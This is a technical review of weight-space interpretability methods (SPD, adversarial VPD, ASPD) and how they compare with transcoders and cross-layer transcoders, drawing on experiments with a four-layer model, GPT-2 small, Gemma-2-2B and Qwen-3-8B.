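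They tested the new version on induction, the ability to continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Each sequence had 64 tokens, and one special token appeared twice, once at a random position and once at the end. The model, a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer and no MLPs, had to predict the token that followed the special token's first appearance. To solve the task, the first layer has to mark the token that comes after the special one, and the second layer, at the final position, has to find the marked token and copy it.

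SPD recovered these two steps. Of the 100 subcomponents available for each matrix, it used one in each query and key matrix, one in the first layer's value matrix and 11 in the second layer's. Christensen and Smith think the last matrix needs more because it has to carry the identity of one token out of 128. They also worked out that the first key subcomponent matches each token with the position that follows it. When they removed the position information from the copied token's query, its attention to the special token fell from 1.0 to 0.09.

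The decomposed model's predictions and second-layer attention were almost identical to the original's (the attention had a KL divergence of 0.002). Its first-layer attention differed noticeably, with a divergence of 0.385. This difference may be harmless, because the loss counted only the final prediction, which depends on first-layer attention at just one position. But it shows that a decomposition can match a model's outputs without matching all of its internal behavior.

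Their second experiment used GPT-2 small and only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". With so little data, training a decomposition can create a new, smaller circuit in weights that neither sentence needs, such as a few subcomponents in the last layer that just output "golf". To prevent this, Christensen and Smith replaced a random subset of the matrices with their decomposed versions at each training step and left the others unchanged. A shortcut in one layer then couldn't depend on the rest of the model being decomposed too.

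The decomposition had 96 active subcomponents. In the first layer's MLP, two were active only for Kobe Bryant, on the tokens "obe" and "Bryant", and one only for Tiger Woods, on "Woods". In the original model, Christensen and Smith removed the part of the weight matrix that maps the direction each of these subcomponents reads to the direction it writes. The probability of the correct sport fell sharply for the targeted athlete and changed little for the other. For Bryant, removing the directions for both of his names worked best. The model could still name Tiger Woods as the most famous athlete in golf, so the edit had affected only the step from athlete to sport.

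From this, Christensen and Smith suggest that some facts originate in the first MLP, whereas earlier research had placed them nearer the middle of the network. Because the intervention changed the original weights and not a substitute, it is good evidence that the first MLP contributes to these two answers, but weaker evidence about where the model stores facts in general. They checked their edits against 100 other factual sentences to make sure the damage was not widespread, but they decomposed the model on only two sentences. They also had no independently known answer to compare with and didn't test the decomposition against worst-case masks.

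## Adversarial ablation and the decomposition of a whole language model

Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD, because APD was already taken) adds a search for the worst masks to SPD. Bushnaq and colleagues published it through Goodfire in May 2026 and used it to decompose all four layers of the small language model from our first example, on ordinary text. When they had earlier tried SPD on language models, they found faults they had missed in toy networks. The main fault was that random masks are too easy a test.

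### Why random masks are too weak a test

Suppose SPD gives 1,000 subcomponents an importance of 0 on some input. Half of them raise the score of a certain token by 0.01 each, and the other half lower it by 0.01 each. If all of them are present, or all absent, the effects cancel exactly. With random masks, whose values have a variance of 1/12, the score typically shifts by

$$0.01 \times \sqrt{1000/12} \approx 0.09$$

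which changes the token's odds by less than 10%. The worst masks keep the 500 effects that raise the score and remove the 500 that lower it. They shift the score by 500 × 0.01 = 5, which multiplies the token's odds by about 150. Random draws almost never come near this. Fewer than one in 20 million would shift the score by even 0.5, so SPD's training has almost no chance to correct the fault.

Real decompositions had the same weakness. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained them with random masks alone, they could find masks that made the model's output match the original less closely than random output would.

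### Searching for the worst masks

VPD uses the same mask formula as SPD, $m = g + (1-g)r$, but adjusts the numbers $r$ by gradient ascent to make the output error as large as possible. After each forward pass, it computes how the error would change if each $r$ were slightly larger. It then moves every $r$ in the direction that increases the error, and resets any value below 0 or above 1 to the nearest limit.

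In the example, suppose the token's score starts slightly too high. The error grows when $r$ increases for a subcomponent that raises the score or decreases for one that lowers it. If each step changes every $r$ by 0.1, the shift grows by nearly 1 in the first step and reaches 5 by the tenth.

Training can then reduce the error by raising the importance of the responsible subcomponents, so that the search can't ablate them, or by changing them so that the output no longer depends on their effects canceling out.

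A thorough search at every training step would be expensive. VPD keeps the values of $r$ from one step to the next and improves them three times per step while the texts change. Bushnaq and colleagues concede that this shortcut isn't principled, because the search could get stuck at masks that no longer do much harm. To evaluate a finished decomposition, they start a new search on each batch and run it for more steps. (Their decomposition survives short searches but not long ones.)

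An unrestricted search would reject some good decompositions, because it could add up the slight interference from circuits that are idle on an input. It is often hard to tell which weights are idle. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability publication, examines how a one-layer transformer completes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". It was unclear which weights improve the model's predictions in some context and which are noise that does little harm.

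Bushnaq and colleagues want the search to find systematic faults and ignore this kind of noise, so in evaluation it must use the same $r$ for every text in a batch. If the same 500 subcomponents raise the score on every text, a single set of masks does damage on all of them. But if a different half of the subcomponents raises the score on each text, masks that shift the score by 5 on one text typically shift it by only about 0.16 on another.

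For example, someone who wanted to erase a model's knowledge of biology would apply one set of masks to every text. If the decomposition had a systematic fault, the edit could spoil the model's output on many unrelated subjects. Masks that happened to match the noise in one text would spoil the output only for that text.

### The five loss terms

VPD trains the subcomponents and their importance values together to minimize

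$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathcal{L}_{\text{worst}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathcal{L}_{\text{random}} + \beta_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{imp}} + \beta_4\mathcal{L}_{\text{freq}} + \beta_5\mathcal{L}_{\text{sum}}$$

For a batch of $B$ texts with $T$ tokens each, the two output terms are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{random}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_b D\big(f(x_b|W),\, f(x_b|W'(r))\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{worst}} = \max_r \frac{1}{B}\sum_b D\big(f(x_b|W),\, f(x_b|W'(r))\big)$$

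where $D$ is the KL divergence and $W'(r)$ are the masked matrices. In $\mathcal{L}_{\text{random}}$, the values of $r$ are random. In $\mathcal{L}_{\text{worst}}$, they come from the search, which only approximates the true maximum. Random masks are still useful because they keep training from stalling early on and from neglecting ordinary masks in favor of the worst ones. SPD masked either all the matrices or one at a time, whereas VPD masks a random selection of them, which covers more combinations at less cost.

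The remaining terms are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{imp}} = \frac{1}{BT}\sum_{l,c} s_c^l, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{freq}} = \frac{1}{BT}\sum_{l,c} s_c^l \log_2(1+s_c^l), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{sum}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_l \|\Delta^l\|^2$$

where $s_c^l = \sum_{b,t} |g_{b,t,c}^l|^p$ adds up a subcomponent's importance over all the tokens in the batch. The power $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. With $p = 2$, an importance of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the sum, but with $p = 0.4$ it adds 0.40. Training therefore starts with a penalty that is easy to minimize and ends with one that is closer to a count.

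The matrix $\Delta^l$ is what remains of the original matrix $W^l$ after subtracting its subcomponents. VPD treats this remainder as an extra part, so the parts add up exactly to the original weights. The remainder's importance is always 0, so the network has to work without it. The coefficient $\beta_5$ is large ($10^7$), which keeps the remainder small. The coefficients for importance and frequency are $2 \times 10^{-4}$ and $10^{-4}$.

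The frequency penalty, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{freq}}$, addresses a fault that does not involve masks. In some decompositions, Bushnaq and colleagues noticed subcomponents that seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the activation pointed along the direction the subcomponent reads and the other when it pointed the opposite way.

A rank-one matrix can combine two computations if they have a direction in common. Suppose one mechanism reads direction $a$ in texts about chess, another reads direction $b$ in recipes, and both write direction $u$. Their sum is

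$$u a^\top + u b^\top = u(a+b)^\top$$

which still has rank one. If each mechanism matters on 7 tokens in a batch, a merged subcomponent is important on 14 tokens, and two separate ones are important on 7 each. The importance penalty is based on a total of 14 either way, so it gives training no reason to separate them. The frequency penalty does, because it is based on 14 × log₂ 15 = 54.7 for the merged subcomponent and 2 × 7 × log₂ 8 = 42 for the separate ones.

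The logarithm comes from an argument about description length. An error in a subcomponent does more damage when more tokens depend on that subcomponent, so frequently used subcomponents need a more precise description, which takes more bits. But Bushnaq and colleagues arrived at the formula largely by trial and error, and they aren't confident it's the best choice.

SPD predicted each subcomponent's importance with a separate tiny MLP, which took a single number as input. VPD instead uses one eight-layer transformer, which takes as input the activations entering all the matrices, at every position in the text, and predicts all the importance values together. Going by its published dimensions, this transformer has about 540 million weights, roughly 19 times as many as the matrices it helps to decompose. Researchers have to run it to find out which subcomponents matter on a new text, even though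 it isn't part of the decomposition.

### What the decomposition contains

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices, six per layer, which hold 28 million of its 67 million weights. They did not decompose the embedding matrix, which holds the other 39 million. The model uses this matrix both to look up vectors for tokens and to compute the final scores.

The decomposition began with 38,912 subcomponents and ran for 400,000 training steps. At the end, 9,972 were alive, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. On an average token, 205 had an importance above zero, about 2% of those alive. That is eight or nine per matrix, whereas an undivided matrix in this model can have a rank of up to 768.

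| Layer | Subcomponents alive | In use per token |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| Second | 848 | 18.9 |
| Third | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| Fourth | 3,472 | 92.0 |

Many subcomponents respond to something recognizable. In the second layer's attention block, for example, one value subcomponent responds to "and", "or" and "but", and one output subcomponent responds to the titles and introductions of texts, particularly scientific papers.

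Bushnaq and colleagues now group subcomponents into components with an algorithm instead of by eye. The algorithm starts with every subcomponent on its own and repeatedly merges pairs, favoring merges that shorten the description of what the network uses on each token. One resulting component joins value subcomponents from the second and third layers that respond to left angle brackets. The algorithm considers only whether subcomponents are important at the same token, so it can miss mechanisms whose query and key subcomponents work at different tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used the groups, because they could usually interpret the subcomponents individually.

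### Attention to the previous token

Bushnaq and colleagues found that one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, each spanning several heads, account for much of the second layer's attention to the preceding token.

A head's attention depends on scores that compare the current token with each earlier one. Let $x_t$ be the activation at the current token and $x_{t-\tau}$ the activation $\tau$ tokens earlier. If we write the query and key matrices as sums of subcomponents, the score in head $h$ becomes

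$$\text{score}_h = \sum_{c,c'} \big(v^Q_c \cdot x_t\big)\,\big(u^{Q,h}_c \cdot R_\tau\, u^{K,h}_{c'}\big)\,\big(v^K_{c'} \cdot x_{t-\tau}\big)$$

where $R_\tau$ is a rotation that tells the model how far apart the tokens are. Each term belongs to one pair of subcomponents. The outer factors measure how strongly the query subcomponent responds to the current token and the key subcomponent to the earlier one. The middle factor depends only on the weights, the head and the distance. If the outer factors are 2 and 3, and the middle factor is 0.5 in one head and −0.1 in another, the pair adds 3 to the score in one head and subtracts 0.6 in the other. With 15 query and 48 key subcomponents alive in the second layer, there are 720 pairs to consider.

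Query subcomponent 316 and key subcomponent 329 have the largest weights in their matrices and are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, respectively. In several heads, including the "previous token" head, the middle factor for this pair is large when the tokens are close together and weak or negative when they are far apart.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether the pair causes the behavior by removing query subcomponents one at a time. Removing subcomponent 316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any of the others had no distinguishable effect.

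That ablation alone doesn't show which key subcomponent is involved, because 316 also works with others. With key subcomponent 119, for instance, it directs attention to punctuation, brackets and line breaks, at distances that vary by head. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore also recomputed the attention on individual texts without the contribution of the pair 316 and 329. Attention to recent tokens disappeared in all the heads that had attended to them strongly or moderately, which is good evidence that a single pair produces the behavior across heads. Each head seems to move different information from the recent tokens, but the evidence for that is weak.

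Other pairs matter only in particular contexts. Query subcomponent 308 responds strongly to most linking verbs, such as "is" and "seems", but it is usually important only if a word like "it" or "there" came earlier. This follows from the formula, because a query subcomponent affects attention only if some key subcomponent responds to an earlier token, and the two key subcomponents that 308 mainly pairs with respond to "it" and to "there". The match is crude, since a verb may attend to an unrelated "it" in a previous sentence. The pattern occurs mostly in one head, and another head contributes less.

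With VPD, researchers can therefore use the model's own weights to explain some of the attention patterns that transcoder graphs take as given.

### Circuits that are always in use

In an online discussion of the paper, a reader suggested that the method relies on each component affecting only a small share of tokens. One of VPD's developers replied that the method had found the previous-token pair, which the model uses on nearly every token. But the developer agreed that if a layer had many circuits all in use at every position of every text, the method would have trouble separating them.

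A little algebra shows why. The same matrix can be a sum of two rank-one pieces in different ways:

$$u_1v_1^\top + u_2v_2^\top = u_1(v_1+v_2)^\top + (u_2-u_1)v_2^\top$$

If the network needs both pieces on every token, their importance is always 1 and so are their masks. VPD then never ablates either piece, and the penalties are the same for both divisions, so nothing in the training favors the correct one. If some texts produce no activation along $v_1$, the network needs only the second piece of the left division on those texts, but both pieces of the right division. VPD can therefore distinguish the two divisions only if the network sometimes uses one piece without the other.

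The developer expected the problem to be much more manageable when circuits are not in use almost all the time, unless they are always used together. This probably explains why the previous-token pair was easy to find, since most other subcomponents in that layer are important on only a fraction of tokens. A model with many circuits in one layer that are almost always in use would be a harder test.

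### Tracing one prediction

Bushnaq and colleagues followed a computation through all four layers by drawing attribution graphs with subcomponents in place of latents. In one example, "The princess lost her crown," the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost".

Even a simple prompt tends to involve hundreds of subcomponents, so they first looked for those that matter to this one prediction. They kept the subcomponents fixed and trained new importance values for this prompt alone. The new values had to be as low as possible while "her" kept a high probability under both random and worst-case masks. This left 150 subcomponents. The influence of a subcomponent $c'$ on a later one $c$ is

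$$\text{attr}(c' \to c) = \left(\frac{\partial a_c}{\partial a_{c'}}\right)^{\!*} a_{c'}\, g_{c'}$$

where $a$ is the dot product of the activation with the direction a subcomponent reads. The star means that the gradient doesn't pass through any other subcomponent, so the formula counts only direct influence.

Goodfire's *Paper Summary* describes two pathways in the graph. One carries the information that the subject is female. It runs from "princess" through the first layer's MLP to the last layer's attention block, which moves the information to "lost" as part of its usual attention to the previous token. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the last subcomponent on this pathway from the original model, the model's top prediction changed to "his". The other pathway runs through the third layer's MLP, which detects the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely.

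One of the first-layer subcomponents on the "female" pathway also responds to various other contexts, perhaps especially scientific ones, so the frequency penalty hasn't eliminated subcomponents with several roles.

The graph for "The prince lost his crown" had 160 subcomponents, including 95 of the 150 from the "princess" graph at the same positions. The subcomponents that carry the female information were absent. The model seems to predict "his" unless something indicates a woman.

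Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the "princess" search without random or worst-case masks, setting each mask equal to the importance value. This left only six subcomponents, nearly all from the same two pathways. With all others removed, these six gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than in the original model. That probability was 0.969 under random masks but fell below 0.0005 under worst-case masks. The six are enough to produce the word, but they leave out the parts of the model that suppress other predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much earlier research on small subnetworks has the same problem, because it didn't use worst-case masks. Their own larger graph is also incomplete, since worst-case masks reduce the probability of "her" to 0.443.

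A second example shows attention layers working in sequence. In "< u , v >", the model has to predict ">" after "v". The second layer brings information about the opening bracket to "v", which helps activate query subcomponents in the third layer that direct attention to opening brackets. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the third layer's attention output subcomponents at "v", the probability of ">" fell from 0.547 to 0.02, while that of ")" rose from 0.079 to 0.279. The model still predicted a closing bracket, but no longer the kind that matched the opening one.

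Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that an attribution graph does not yet explain the computation. Nobody could calculate the model's output from the graph alone. Each connection is a single number measured on one prompt, not a rule for how one subcomponent's activation determines another's. The numbers also come from gradients, which SPD and VPD do not use to measure importance.

The missing functions are hardest to work out in the MLPs. A subcomponent of an MLP's second matrix reads a combination of 3,072 neurons, each of which may respond nonlinearly to all the subcomponents of the first matrix at once. Bushnaq and colleagues roughly estimated how much the first matrix's subcomponents interact, based on whether they connect to the same neurons and are important on the same tokens. In the first layer, many of the strong interactions were between subcomponents of the same component, or involved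 a few subcomponents that interacted with almost everything. If that pattern holds, researchers could study most of the interactions in small groups. But the estimate doesn't measure how much these interactions affect the model's output.

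## The case for decomposing weights and activations together

VPD uses a model's activations to divide its weights, because its importance network takes those activations as input. Some researchers conclude that dividing weights and dividing activations are two ways of describing the same computation. Christensen and Smith call parameter methods "complementary" to sparse dictionaries. Goodfire points out that dividing the weights also divides the activations, since each subcomponent reads from one direction and writes to another.

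Bushnaq and colleagues come close to this position when they compare the goals of the two approaches. A sparse dictionary is meant to give a short description of the activations in a forward pass, and VPD is meant to give a short description of the weights that the pass needs. Researchers want a short description of the computation itself, including its nonlinear steps, and Bushnaq and colleagues call their own target "merely a proxy" for that.

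In *Weights Read and Write Features* (September 2026), Cao, Pruinelli and Thai divide weights and activations together. They argue that a weight matrix can be divided in many ways and that activations supply the information needed to choose one.

VPD also uses data to choose among divisions, but its training signal comes only from changes in the model's final predictions. In a deep model, that signal has to pass back through all the later layers. Cao and colleagues instead train on the output of the matrix itself. *Brain Dump on Parameter Decompositions, Transcoders, etc*, a blog post of untested ideas by guydar, similarly suggests using both weights and data, but to train transcoders. It proposes starting a transcoder's training from copies of the MLP's own weights, because these must contain the information needed to separate the features, but guydar expects that researchers will need data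 as well.

### One sparse code for features and weights

Cao and colleagues call their method activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD). It approximates a matrix's output $y_t = Wx_t$ at token $t$ by a sum of rank-one components, each with a gate $g$ that turns it on or off:

$$\hat{y}_t = \sum_c g_{t,c}\,(v_c \cdot x_t)\,u_c$$

Ideally, each component would be connected to only a few activation features. Enforcing this directly would require removing each component to see which features change, or removing each feature to see which gates change. With 36,864 of each, there are about 1.4 billion pairs to check at every training step.

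ASPD avoids this by matching them one to one. A sparse autoencoder reads the residual stream $r_t$ and produces latent values $s_{t,c}$. Each latent has its own weight component, which is on exactly when the latent is:

$$g_{t,c} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s_{t,c} > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Training minimizes two reconstruction errors together:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|y_t - \hat{y}_t\|^2 + \lambda\,\|r_t - \hat{r}_t\|^2$$

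Here $\hat{r}_t$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of the residual stream. The first term trains the active components to reproduce what the matrix does, and the second trains the latents to reconstruct the activations. A BatchTopK rule keeps the average number of active latents at 32.

The gate depends only on whether the latent is active. The latent's value, whether 0.1 or 10, affects the reconstruction of the residual stream but not the component's contribution.

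The autoencoder reads the residual stream, even when the matrix's own input is something else, such as the neuron values inside an MLP. When Cao and colleagues used the matrix's own input instead, most components were active on only a few unrelated tokens. They suspect these inner activations contain too little of the residual stream's information. Because the autoencoder reads the residual stream, its code can include features the matrix ignores. Cao and colleagues assume the components for such features will end up with very small weights.

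### Is a transcoder a parameter decomposition?

Cao and colleagues also claim that a transcoder is a special case of parameter decomposition. Leaving out biases, a transcoder's output is

$$\sum_c \text{ReLU}(v_c \cdot x)\,u_c = \sum_c g_c\,(v_c \cdot x)\,u_c, \qquad g_c = 1 \text{ if } v_c \cdot x > 0, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

The two sides are equal because a ReLU acts as an on-off gate. The right-hand side is ASPD's formula, except that the gate depends on the same direction that the component reads, whereas ASPD's gate can depend on something else. $\lambda$ is zero because a transcoder has no residual stream to reconstruct. Cao and colleagues call this version PD Transcoder.

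The algebra is correct, but it applies to fewer transcoders than claimed. With a bias $b_c$, an active latent also writes a fixed amount $b_c u_c$ regardless of the input, which no rank-one piece of a matrix can do. The derivation also assumes that the transcoder imitates a single matrix, but transcoders normally imitate a larger part of the network such as an MLP, as *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes. A piece that maps an MLP's input directly to its output isn't part of either of the MLP's matrices.

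A more important difference is that a transcoder can reproduce a layer's outputs without its latents adding up to the layer's weights. Suppose a layer multiplies a single number by 3. A transcoder could use one latent for positive inputs, with $v = 1$ and $u = 3$, and another for negative inputs, with $v = -1$ and $u = -3$. The output is always right, but each latent corresponds to a weight of 3, so together they make 6, twice the original weight. If the input is 0.5 and we switch on the second component as well, the output doubles from 1.5 to 3. The pair therefore fails both of VPD's main requirements, that the components sum to the original weights and that researchers can remove or keep the unneeded ones in any combination.

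A transcoder counts as a parameter decomposition only if we drop both demands. The methods then share a form, which is a sum of fixed pieces with gates that depend on the input. This form is common. For example, guydar shows that the MLPs in Meta's Llama models already have it, because we can write them as fixed pieces, each multiplied by a gate between 0 and 1. So a division isn't necessarily the right one just because it has this form.

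The derivation still narrows the disagreement. If both camps can train the same kind of object, they disagree about what to require of it, and researchers can add or drop each requirement and compare the results.

### Tests on three pretrained models

Cao and colleagues compared ASPD, PD Transcoder, VPD, and a version of VPD with ASPD's local reconstruction loss added. Each method divided one matrix from each of three models: the first MLP matrix in layer 0 of GPT-2 small, the second MLP matrix in layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, and the attention output matrix in layer 17 of Qwen-3-8B. They trained on 2 billion tokens, with 24,576 components for GPT-2 small and 36,864 for each of the other two models.

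They used the intruder test, in which guessing scores 0.20, and had a language model judge 200 components per method, ten times each.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| PD Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| VPD, importance above 0.1 only | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| VPD with local loss | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
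| VPD with local loss, importance above 0.1 only | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.34 |

On the two larger models, VPD did little better than guessing. Its components were also more redundant than ASPD's. On Gemma, the sets of tokens that activated two VPD components overlapped by 44% on average, compared with 3% for ASPD. Some rows ignore importance values below 0.1, as Bushnaq and colleagues do in their own intruder tests. Ignoring these values helped VPD a lot on GPT-2 small, but not on the larger models.

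ASPD's intruder-test scores measure how recognizable the sparse code is, because a component counts as active whenever its latent is active. The scores would be the same even if the rank-one pieces attached to the latents were meaningless.

In a second test, Cao and colleagues trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the matrix's output and found which of its latents each component affected most. A judge compared the texts that activated the component with those that activated the latent, giving 3 points if they were similar, 2 if it was unsure and 1 if they were different. ASPD scored higher than random pairs by 1.02 on GPT-2 small, 0.30 on Gemma and 0.61 on Qwen. For VPD, the differences were 0.31, −0.02 and 0.17. PD Transcoder did about as well as ASPD, so ASPD's advantage over VPD on this test doesn't depend on training the components to describe activations too.

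In the editing test, they chose a latent of the separate autoencoder, subtracted from the original matrix the components with the largest estimated effect on that latent, and ran the model again. On Qwen, the chosen latent accounted for 5.3% of the total change in latents with ASPD, 5.0% with PD Transcoder and 2.0% with VPD. Compared with removing the same number of random components, editing was 6.7 times as precise with ASPD, 2.5 times with PD Transcoder and 0.9 times with VPD. When they targeted up to 50 latents at once, the ratio reached 11.1 for ASPD and was 0.8 for VPD.

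The large gap between ASPD and PD Transcoder in these ratios comes mostly from the comparison edits, where random ASPD components had less effect on the chosen latent. The shares for the real edits were nearly equal. ASPD's advantage over VPD is clearer. But Cao and colleagues measured changes only on tokens where a target latent was active. A change to the weights applies to every token, so the test could miss damage to other text.

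They also tried adding VPD's requirements to PD Transcoder. A penalty for not summing to the original matrix lowered its intruder score from 0.54 to 0.45 on GPT-2 small and from 0.60 to 0.36 on Qwen. Random ablation during training lowered the scores on all three models to between 0.18 and 0.24. With the local loss in place, dropping the ablations from VPD reduced its score on GPT-2 small from 0.43 to 0.28 but raised it slightly on the other two models.

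Cao and colleagues left both demands out of ASPD. They still think the ablation demand is valuable, because it should prevent feature splitting and allow components to be edited separately, but they aren't sure large models can be divided into such components.

### Finding a known circuit in the weights

Cao and colleagues also applied ASPD to all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small, with 6,144 components for each matrix. They then looked for a circuit that Kevin Wang and others had described in 2022 in terms of attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". In the 2022 account, some heads detect that "John" has already appeared, another group uses this information to steer attention away from "John", and a last group copies the remaining name.

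ASPD found components that fit this account. In one head of layer 3, a query component and a key component that respond to "John" make the second "John" attend to the first, and an output component then signals a repeated name. A head in layer 5 produces a related signal by detecting a recurring pattern. Both signals reach a head in layer 8, where a query component for prepositions and a key component for names make the final "to" attend to the second "John". When Cao and colleagues removed these two components from the model's weights, much of that attention disappeared. Finally, a head in layer 9 attends to "Mary", and a value component for female words promotes women's names and suppresses men's.

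This is more detailed than a list of heads, and the edits changed the model's own weights. But Cao and colleagues used the 2022 circuit to decide which heads and tokens to examine, so the result is only weak evidence that ASPD would reveal an unknown circuit. They analyzed a single prompt. They found no component specific to "Mary", so their account explains the model's preference for a woman's name better than its choice of "Mary". Several components seemed to do the same job, and Cao and colleagues say this may be feature splitting.

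To trace connections between components, they score how strongly a component $c_1$ feeds a later one, $c_2$:

$$\text{score}(c_1, c_2) = \mathbb{E}\big[g_{t,c_2}\,g_{t,c_1}(v_{c_1}\cdot x_t)\big]\,(u_{c_1}\cdot v_{c_2})$$

The score is large if $c_1$ contributes strongly when $c_2$ is on and writes in the direction that $c_2$ reads. For example, in the layer 7 MLP, a component for NBC, ABC and Fox has a strong connection to one for news in general. But the score ignores the nonlinear function applied by the neurons between the two MLP matrices, so ASPD has the same gap as VPD's attribution graphs.

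### How VPD's developers could reply

VPD's developers don't appear to have published a response, but they could make the obvious objection that competitors ran the comparison. Cao and colleagues used the same loss coefficients for VPD on all three models, although Goodfire had acknowledged that VPD's predecessor was sensitive to such settings. Better tuning might improve VPD's results. Cao and colleagues did try adjusting the sparsity penalty automatically, but VPD's score on Qwen stayed at chance.

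They divided one matrix at a time, which may also matter. VPD is designed to divide all of a model's matrices together, and masking just one in a large model may barely change the model's predictions, leaving VPD with little to learn from. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the local loss should have solved the problem but helped only modestly.

Until someone shows good results at this size, the scores count against the claim by Bushnaq and colleagues that their approach is "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey say that scaling the approach up takes vast amounts of computing power, and they propose decomposing only the parts of the network that process chosen inputs.

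A better argument for VPD concerns faithfulness, which intruder scores don't measure. If a matrix reads color and shape separately, as in the colored-shapes example from the case against dictionaries, but the sparse code has a latent for each combination, ASPD can give the "blue square" latent a component that writes the matrix's output for blue plus its output for square. The total is correct and the component is easy to recognize, but it combines two things the matrix computes separately.

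This component would fail under VPD's masks. To be harmless when it isn't needed, it must read 1 from a blue square and 0 from the other three objects. But if the activations for color and shape add up, the activations for a blue square and a red circle have the same sum as those for a blue circle and a red square. The component's readings would then have to satisfy 1 + 0 = 0 + 0, which is impossible. ASPD avoids this contradiction only because its gate switches the component off.

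Grounding the division of weights in activations can therefore carry over the dictionary's mistakes. Cao and colleagues don't report how close ASPD's components come to summing to the original matrix, or how well they withstand random or worst-case masks.

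## Which account is more faithful to the network

ASPD scores well, but its components may only reproduce the weight matrix's output without describing what the matrix does. The same doubt applies to any decomposition. The main advantage VPD's developers claim over transcoders is mechanistic faithfulness, the degree to which a decomposition describes how the network itself computes. Transcoders approximate each layer with a function of a different form.

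### Why the right output is not enough

A decomposition that has found a network's mechanisms should reproduce the network's output on an input when only the mechanisms used on that input are kept. If it can't, it has missed a mechanism or included a spurious one. But a correct output doesn't show that the mechanisms are right, because different procedures can give the same answer. For example, a program can multiply 6 by 7 by repeated addition or by looking up the product in a table.

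Bushnaq and colleagues found that they could get almost perfect reconstruction with the importance values as masks by adding the reconstruction error to the training loss. They leave it out because a better score obtained this way wouldn't show that the decomposition had captured more of the model's computation.

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a small example of a transcoder misrepresenting a network. The network computes the absolute value of each input coordinate $x_i$ with two neurons, as $\text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$. A transcoder trained on varied data recovered these neurons. Olah then repeated one input vector, with 1 in the first three coordinates and 0 elsewhere, in 5% of the data. With this change, the transcoder devoted a latent to that vector.

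Such a latent could write $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$ to each of the first three outputs. On the repeated input its value is 1, so the output is correct, and a sparsity penalty favors it because one latent is active instead of three. But the network contains no such unit. If the third input falls to 0.9, the network's first three outputs are 1, 1 and 0.9, whereas this latent alone gives 0.9 for all three.

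Olah thinks the field underestimated how much changed when it moved from sparse autoencoders to transcoders. An autoencoder describes what an activation contains, and any accurate, readable description will do. A transcoder is supposed to describe a computation, so it can be accurate on its training data and still misdescribe that computation. Each transcoder has to predict its layer's true output after a single nonlinear step, which somewhat limits how far its description can depart from the real computation.

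That limit is looser for a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose early latents can write directly to later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this on a network that computes a Boolean function in two steps. The first layer computes whether exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is true, and likewise for $c$ and $d$, and the second layer combines the results. The CLT matched every output but computed the second layer's answer directly from the inputs. Once a latent is active, having it write to one more layer reduces sparsity little or not at all.

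Even if the outputs always agree, this difference matters once someone changes the network. Cutting the connection between the two layers destroys the original network's answer, but someone relying on the CLT would expect the answer to stay the same. Researchers can therefore test faithfulness without knowing the true mechanisms, by checking a decomposition's predictions about altered networks and unfamiliar inputs.

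### VPD against transcoders on the same model

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with per-layer transcoders (PLTs) and CLTs on their four-layer language model. They replaced all four MLPs at once with each method's reconstruction and measured the rise in cross-entropy loss. The transcoders were trained in the usual way, layer by layer.

Since a subcomponent and a latent are different kinds of object, the researchers counted the active parts in three ways:

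- **Per module.** This is the plain count of active latents in each transcoder layer, or of active subcomponents in each weight matrix.
- **Per reconstructed MLP.** VPD needs parts from two matrices to rebuild one MLP, so ten per matrix become 20. With ten CLT latents active in each layer, the fourth MLP's reconstruction uses 40, because latents from all the earlier layers contribute to it.
- **By number of parameters.** Leaving out biases, a PLT latent in this model has 768 + 768 = 1,536 numbers and an MLP subcomponent has 3,840. A CLT latent in the first layer also has 3,840, because it needs a separate output vector for each of the four layers.

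At equal sparsity, VPD raised the loss less than either kind of transcoder under all three counts, so the result probably doesn't depend on the choice of unit. However, the test measures the model's predictions, and VPD trains on those predictions while the transcoders don't. Bushnaq and colleagues concede that the comparison is arguably unfair for this reason.

There is separate evidence that the difference in training matters. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* replaced MLPs in Gemma 3 4B with their own most active neurons, followed by one trained linear map. These neurons reconstructed the MLP's output much less accurately than transcoders did, yet the model's predictions stayed closer to the original. Some of what transcoders learn to reconstruct therefore seems irrelevant to what the model predicts. (The linear map had an advantage too, since its training included the predictions.)

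VPD lost its lead when Bushnaq and colleagues trained the transcoders on the final output as well. The best PLTs with 16 active latents per layer raised the loss by 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for VPD in the same test.

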